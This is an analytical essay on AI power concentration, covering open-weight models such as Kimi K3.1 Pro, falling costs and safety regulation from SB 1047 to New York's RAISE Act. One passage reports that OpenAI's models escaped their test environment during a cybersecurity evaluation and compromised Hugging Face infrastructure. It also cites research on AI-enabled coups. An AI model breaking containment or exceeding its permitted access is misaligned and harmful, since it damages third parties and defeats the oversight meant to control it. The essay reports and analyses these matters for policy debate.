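Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and test or dissect them. In August 2026, before K3.1 Pro came out, Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights. Outsiders can test how well the model hacks, but without the data they cannot check exactly what Moonshot removed. Moonshot alone chose what to leave out, though the choice may well have been sensible.

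The right to inspect something doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Widder and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, the open code that protected two-thirds of the world's websites. Reviewers missed it partly because the project ran on $2,000 a year in donations.

K3.1 Pro is too large to run on a laptop, but a university or a medium-sized company could run it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 18 H100 chips. Huawei has announced support for the model on its own systems, so users do not strictly need Nvidia or an American cloud provider. Those who don't run it themselves can pay Moonshot, which charges half the price of Claude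 Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026).

Openness does reduce a supplier's power over the companies that use its model. A company that builds its product on a closed model can lose access or face a sudden price rise. A company with the weights can move them to another data centre, and a developer such as Moonshot cannot take them back. Widder and colleagues underrate this benefit. For most businesses, the freedom to change suppliers probably matters more than the ability to train a base model.

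Outsiders can also adapt the model, but the most valuable kind of adaptation has become expensive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer improves a finished base model. Moonshot did this through trial and error on tasks from hundreds of fields. Anyone with K3's weights could have tried the same, but they would have needed Moonshot's computing budget and its collection of training tasks. The paper contrasts cheap fine-tuning with costly training from scratch and overlooks large-scale post-training, which falls between the two.

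A successor with a new base model needs still more compute, as well as data and skilled staff, which do not come with Moonshot's weights. But the resources needed may be smaller than the article implies. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* says Moonshot competes with Anthropic and OpenAI "with far, far fewer resources". Another newcomer, the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, has released a model with 975 billion parameters and full weights, as *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* notes. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code. The Swiss project is close to what Open Future asked for. It shows that public money can pay for a fully open model, but not yet that such a model can compete with Kimi.

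### Who pays for open models

Private investors largely fund Moonshot's work. One of the biggest is Alibaba, a Chinese counterpart of Big Tech with a large cloud business, which disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36 percent of the company. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, comes from Amazon, one of the article's three central companies. Ergo was 177 days behind the closed models on 3 December, two days after its release. Amazon has an obvious reason to give a model away, since it sells the computing power that customers need to run it. This fits the pattern of Android and PyTorch, although it doesn't prove that Amazon had that motive.

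Outsiders also depend on the builders for new models. They can keep the models they have, but they can't make Moonshot or Amazon release the next one. Closed models are improving so quickly that an open model nobody updates would fall far behind within a year.

### Falling costs

Falling prices seem to offer another way to spread power. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest at first and slows to roughly fivefold a year after two years.

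Lower usage costs make AI available to many more people, but they do not favour open models in particular, and both models in that example are closed. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because closed models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of performance. The estimate also measures the cost of using a model, not of training one. A hospital satisfied with last year's performance can now buy it for very little, but building next year's best model still takes a very large amount of compute.

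## Regulation, safety and the charge of entrenchment

If open models and falling prices don't loosen Big Tech's hold on AI, it is up to governments to do so. Kak, Myers West and Whittaker want governments to act, but they warn in *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech* that policy "often winds up entrenching, rather than mitigating" these companies' power.

A policy can entrench large companies in two ways. It can impose costs that they can afford and smaller rivals cannot, as a licence with expensive tests might. It can also be so weak that it changes nothing, while giving politicians an excuse not to pass anything stronger. Both count as regulatory capture if the companies shape the rules to their own advantage, but the first problem calls for lighter rules and the second for tougher ones. Kak, Myers West and Whittaker worry mostly about the second.

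### Microsoft's £2.5 billion in Britain

The article gives the example of Microsoft, which promised to invest £2.5 billion while Britain's competition regulator was investigating the cloud market. The regulator had begun its inquiry only weeks earlier, in October 2023, after a study recorded complaints about Microsoft from a range of companies. The prime minister had his own reason to welcome the money, since he wanted a home-grown AI sector as his legacy.

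This example shows how a company might buy goodwill, but it doesn't include a policy that entrenched anyone. The authors assert that Microsoft hoped to blunt the investigation. If so, it failed with the investigators, whose July 2025 findings went against it, but they imposed no remedies and recommended a further investigation under a newer law. Six months earlier, the government had replaced the regulator's chairman with a former head of Amazon's British business, as part of a drive to make regulators friendlier to growth. That appointment supports the authors' point better than the investment does.

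### How the remedies would work

The article proposes transparency mandates, liability regimes and structural separation. A transparency mandate requires a company to disclose information it would rather keep private, either to the public or to a regulator. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) explain that the industry "gains its power from information asymmetries". They want disclosures from the whole AI supply chain, in a form the public can use.

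Disclosure laws often achieve less than intended. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which discusses laws such as California's AB 2013 on training data, finds that enforcement falls short of the written rules and that disclosure does not reliably change what companies do. The Stanford paper *AI Regulation* adds that agencies need technical staff to check whether disclosures are true.

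A liability regime determines who pays when an AI system causes harm. Under a negligence rule, the injured person has to show that the developer was careless, while under strict liability they only have to show that the product caused the harm. Either rule gives a developer a financial reason to be careful before release. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that secrecy about testing makes liability hard to establish, so they propose safety documentation modelled on practice in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation software.

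Liability may do little to reduce concentration and could even increase it, because Microsoft can survive a judgment that would bankrupt a start-up. Liability also poses a problem for open models. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched, objects to holding developers liable for "downstream uses they cannot control".

Structural separation is the only one of the remedies aimed directly at concentration. The US Congress imposed a similar separation on railways in 1906, when it barred them from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railway that also mined coal could overcharge rival mines. Applied to AI, separation would make Google, Amazon and Microsoft choose between renting out computing power and selling models. Amazon and Microsoft might also have to sell their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. A cloud provider would then have no models of its own to favour over a customer's.

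As a milder alternative, Equitable Growth suggests nondiscrimination rules that would guarantee access to proprietary models on equal terms. These rules would leave the companies intact but with a motive to cheat, so a regulator would have to watch them constantly. Neither separation nor nondiscrimination rules would create a fourth large cloud provider. Separation could also deprive start-ups of their richest investors, which would make it harder for them to pay for compute.

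### What the authors have said about safety rules

In November 2023 the British government hosted other governments and AI executives at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On the second day the prime minister announced that companies had agreed to let governments test models before release. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), Kak welcomed the momentum towards independent testing but said the voluntary agreement would be "fragile" until it became law. She asked whether the evaluators would have enough money, access and legal protection to be independent. She also wanted "real enforceable consequences" for any harms they found, and said companies should not release systems widely until they had shown they had dealt with the risks.

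She also asked "safety for whom?" She wanted evaluators to examine AI where people use it, and asked what would happen to systems already on the market. She repeated US vice-president Kamala Harris's remark that the risk is existential for an elderly person denied healthcare coverage, or someone falsely imprisoned because of facial recognition.

So Kak objects to rules that companies design for themselves, not to safety rules in general, and in some respects she demands more than many safety advocates do. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) makes the related argument that companies use evaluations, alignment techniques and open releases to steer regulators away from legal requirements and towards voluntary standards.

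Myers West has objected to thresholds that limit a rule to models above a certain size or level of ability. In an interview republished by the AI Now Institute, she said that OpenAI asked for regulation of artificial general intelligence or of very large models, "thus excluding everything that they already have out in commercial use". She also called the thresholds in President Biden's 2023 executive order a "massive carveout", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). In the same article, the governance researcher Markus Anderljung replied that he too would like some regulation of the most widely used models, but that rules for future systems were much easier to pass.

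This objection is weaker now, because the leading products of 2026 are almost certainly larger than the models that Biden's order exempted. It also conflicts with the worry about costs, since a high threshold exempts start-ups, and lowering it to cover more of today's products would burden more small companies. Thresholds based on revenue avoid some of this difficulty, but a rule about frontier models still wouldn't cover a small, biased hiring tool.

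The authors are far more dismissive of existential risk, the possibility that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Just after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google to warn of that danger, Fast Company Middle East published an interview in which Whittaker complained that he had not shown up when colleagues such as Timnit Gebru were risking their careers by criticising AI. OODA Loop quotes her telling MIT Technology Review that "Ghost stories are contagious." Myers West told Jacobin that such talk was "a play to take all the air out of the room" and prevent action in the present. These claims are about motives and attention, and could be correct even if the danger is real.

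### Who fought the safety laws

An obvious reply to the charge of entrenchment is that large companies have mostly fought safety laws, which they would support if the laws served them. Time's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* reported on OpenAI's efforts to weaken the EU's AI Act. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) accused the large companies of trying to leave the most advanced systems unregulated. Jacobin adds that Microsoft was influential in this effort, which failed. The companies then turned to the Act's code of practice for general AI models, whose requirements Meta called "unworkable and technically infeasible", as GZERO Media reported. The European Commission later proposed to delay parts of the Act after complaints from Big Tech, according to ITPro's *Big tech looks set to swerve AI regulations*.

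The best American test is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut it down in an emergency (The Nation, 2024). Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill. The first three sent lawmakers long letters about it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). After amendments, Anthropic decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk supported it.

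*SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* pointed to OpenAI's opposition to the bill and asked whether those who had said it would give Big Tech a permanent monopoly would withdraw the claim. This is a good answer to investors. Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had accused Big Tech of promoting licences that would "largely cut out competitors". Yet in its letter against SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) cited the concerns of "nearly every major developer and investor". The first complaint was about federal policy and the second about a state bill, but it is hard to see why companies that wanted to regulate their rivals out of business would resist a law that would do so.

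The reply doesn't work against Kak, Myers West and Whittaker, because they did not claim that SB 1047 would entrench anyone. In the AI Now Institute's *What to Know About Landmark AI Regulations Proposed in California*, Myers West applauds the preventative approach of what is evidently the same bill, but regrets that it left out harms such as biased pay-setting software. Brennan and colleagues treat the lobbying as evidence for their own view, noting that Sam Altman lobbied against the bill just fifteen months after telling Congress that regulation was "essential".

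Some opponents had no stake in Big Tech's dominance. In joint comments, Mozilla, the model-hosting company Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a nonprofit the article holds up as a model of openness, warned of serious harm to open-source AI (Mozilla, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (Brookings, *Misrepresentations of California's AI Safety Bill*, 2024). He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which was similar to Myers West's earlier objection to thresholds.

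A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, while trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress criticised it. Kak, Myers West and Whittaker would expect a leading developer to support a disclosure law after a stronger bill had failed. Brennan and colleagues compare such support to Microsoft's backing for a facial recognition law in Washington state, which provided for optional audits when many campaigners wanted to ban police use. But SB 53 leaves California free to pass something stronger. Brennan and colleagues most fear a federal law that requires a few disclosures and then stops the states from going further.

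Companies resist rules about everyday harms too. According to Tech Policy Press' *America’s AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to gut Colorado's AI Act, which lost its duty of care, its ban on algorithmic discrimination and its impact assessments. Companies seem to dislike binding rules of either kind, which makes it less likely that they emphasize catastrophic risk because they are comfortable being regulated on it.

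### Severe risks whoever owns the models

Many safety advocates think the dispute over motives is irrelevant, because a model's danger doesn't depend on who owns it. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy, told Jacobin that worrying about extinction is "a very anti-industry belief to have". She argued that if companies are building something that could kill everyone, the law should restrict them very stringently. The computer scientist Deborah Raji gave an explanation of the companies' motives that is more plausible than a conspiracy. She suggested that if they must be the villain, they would prefer the danger to be abstract and far in the future.

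In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* recounts. Myers West's statement to Jacobin that she had seen no convincing evidence of AI systems becoming more autonomous is now out of date. A start-up or a public laboratory could have had the same accident, and structural separation would not have prevented it. Ownership still affects what happens afterwards, because a company has commercial reasons to keep an accident quiet. OpenAI disclosed this one publicly and to European regulators, but Kak argues for legal duties so that the public doesn't have to rely on a company's willingness to disclose.

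### Whether more competitors would make the race worse

"Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech" blames dominance for a "race to the bottom", in which large companies release systems too early to keep their position. But a company without rivals would have no reason to race. According to Jacobin, Google was alarmed by Microsoft's AI-powered Bing, declared a "code red", adjusted how much risk it would accept and released its chatbot Bard over staff objections. Google was already dominant in search, and it hurried because a competitor threatened that position.

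Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI first, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. Extra teams generally increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on cutting corners than on skill. If this is right, an antitrust policy that produced ten equal rivals to OpenAI could make AI less safe.

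The objection is a serious one to competition policy on its own, but Brennan and colleagues ask for strong antitrust enforcement together with testing before and during use. A test that every developer must pass limits how far any of them can neglect safety. Separation might also ease the race a little, because a cloud provider that couldn't sell models would profit whoever won, although it would still want its customers to buy more compute. It would be risky, though, to break up the companies before the tests were in place.

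### Concentrated power as a safety problem

Researchers concerned with AI's present harms and those concerned with losing control of AI are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) compared the two groups in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*. Both groups distrust the companies, worry about competitive pressure and support many of the same policies. The groups disagree most about how likely an uncontrollable AI is.

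Since then, many safety researchers have come to see concentrated power as one of the gravest risks. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a small group, possibly the leaders of an AI company, could use advanced AI to seize a country, because AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have always needed. This fear is more extreme than any in the article, but it leads to a similar demand for outside checks on a few companies.

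However, a safety researcher may accept a small number of developers if that makes them easier to supervise, whereas Kak, Myers West and Whittaker see the small number as the problem. The AI Now Institute still describes the best-known accounts of existential risk as "often disconnected from people's material realities". Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, finds the industry's own camps no better and says two apparently contradictory letters point "toward the same future".

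### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is designed to spare newcomers. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, these developers must publish and follow plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and use third parties in their assessments. A new state office, funded by fees on the developers, will enforce the law.

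The threshold makes it hard to argue that the Act protects large companies from small ones, and so does the opposition to it. Trade groups including NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which both have Amazon, Google and Meta as members, signed the letter against the Act in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. A parents' letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025) accused some of the largest AI companies of "an aggressive lobbying campaign" against even basic safety requirements.

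The complaint about weak rules has more force. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered. The bill that the legislature first passed allowed fines ten times as large. The RAISE Act also doesn't cover cloud contracts or exclusive deals, so it leaves the concentration described in the article unchanged. Still, it gives New York a regulator with its own funding, which is more than the voluntary promises at Bletchley did.

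### Washington's case-by-case controls

The federal government took a different approach in 2026, setting up a framework for early access to new models that critics call de facto licensing. In June it restricted Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) describes export controls on Anthropic and a government-managed launch of OpenAI's latest model. Executives in an industry that had donated heavily to elect Donald Trump complained that this improvised regime was worse than anything Biden had proposed, and asked for formal rules.

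These controls fit neither of the usual complaints about entrenchment, because they were not weak and they fell on two of the leading developers. The AI Now Institute's *Trump’s AI Action Plan to Mix Tech Industry Wishlist with Culture War* records that Kak expected Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan to come "straight from Big Tech's mouth", but the industry plainly did not write the 2026 restrictions.

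Yet official discretion can entrench companies in a way that published rules do not. When a launch depends on officials' goodwill, companies that know the officials have an advantage, and small developers cannot match what large companies spend on lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) reports that AI lobbying spending reached a record $130 million in 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic each set new highs in early 2026.

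The restrictions on Anthropic reportedly followed concerns raised by Amazon's chief executive. If so, Amazon, which supplies Anthropic, owns shares in it and also sells its own models, helped bring about government action against it. This is the year's closest example of what the article describes, infrastructure companies turning their position into political influence. But Amazon's stake in Anthropic stood to lose value, so a sincere worry about security is at least as plausible a motive as a plan to hurt a rival.

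If the formal rules the executives requested were clear, they would help small developers more than large ones, because clear rules make connections less valuable. But they could equally become the industry-written federal standard that Brennan and colleagues warned about. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI was pushing to stop states from passing their own AI laws, while Anthropic argued for tighter regulation. Whether a federal law overrides state AI laws would therefore be a good indication of whose interests it served.

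### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a metric called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

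A ceiling on capability would restrain the leading companies first and give others time to catch up, which would work against entrenchment. But if the leading companies choose how capability is measured and decide which safeguards are adequate, later entrants will have to follow rules written by their competitors. An agreement among rivals to hold back their products may also conflict with competition law unless a government approves it.

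The choice of measure is already in dispute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic (December 2026) offered to collaborate but warned that developers could easily game perplexity, and that using it would push them towards reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), whose gains perplexity largely misses. A measure can favour one company's methods over another's even when everyone involved is sincere about safety. Kak's objection at Bletchley also applies here: a voluntary agreement of this kind will stay fragile until lawmakers who answer to the public write it into law.
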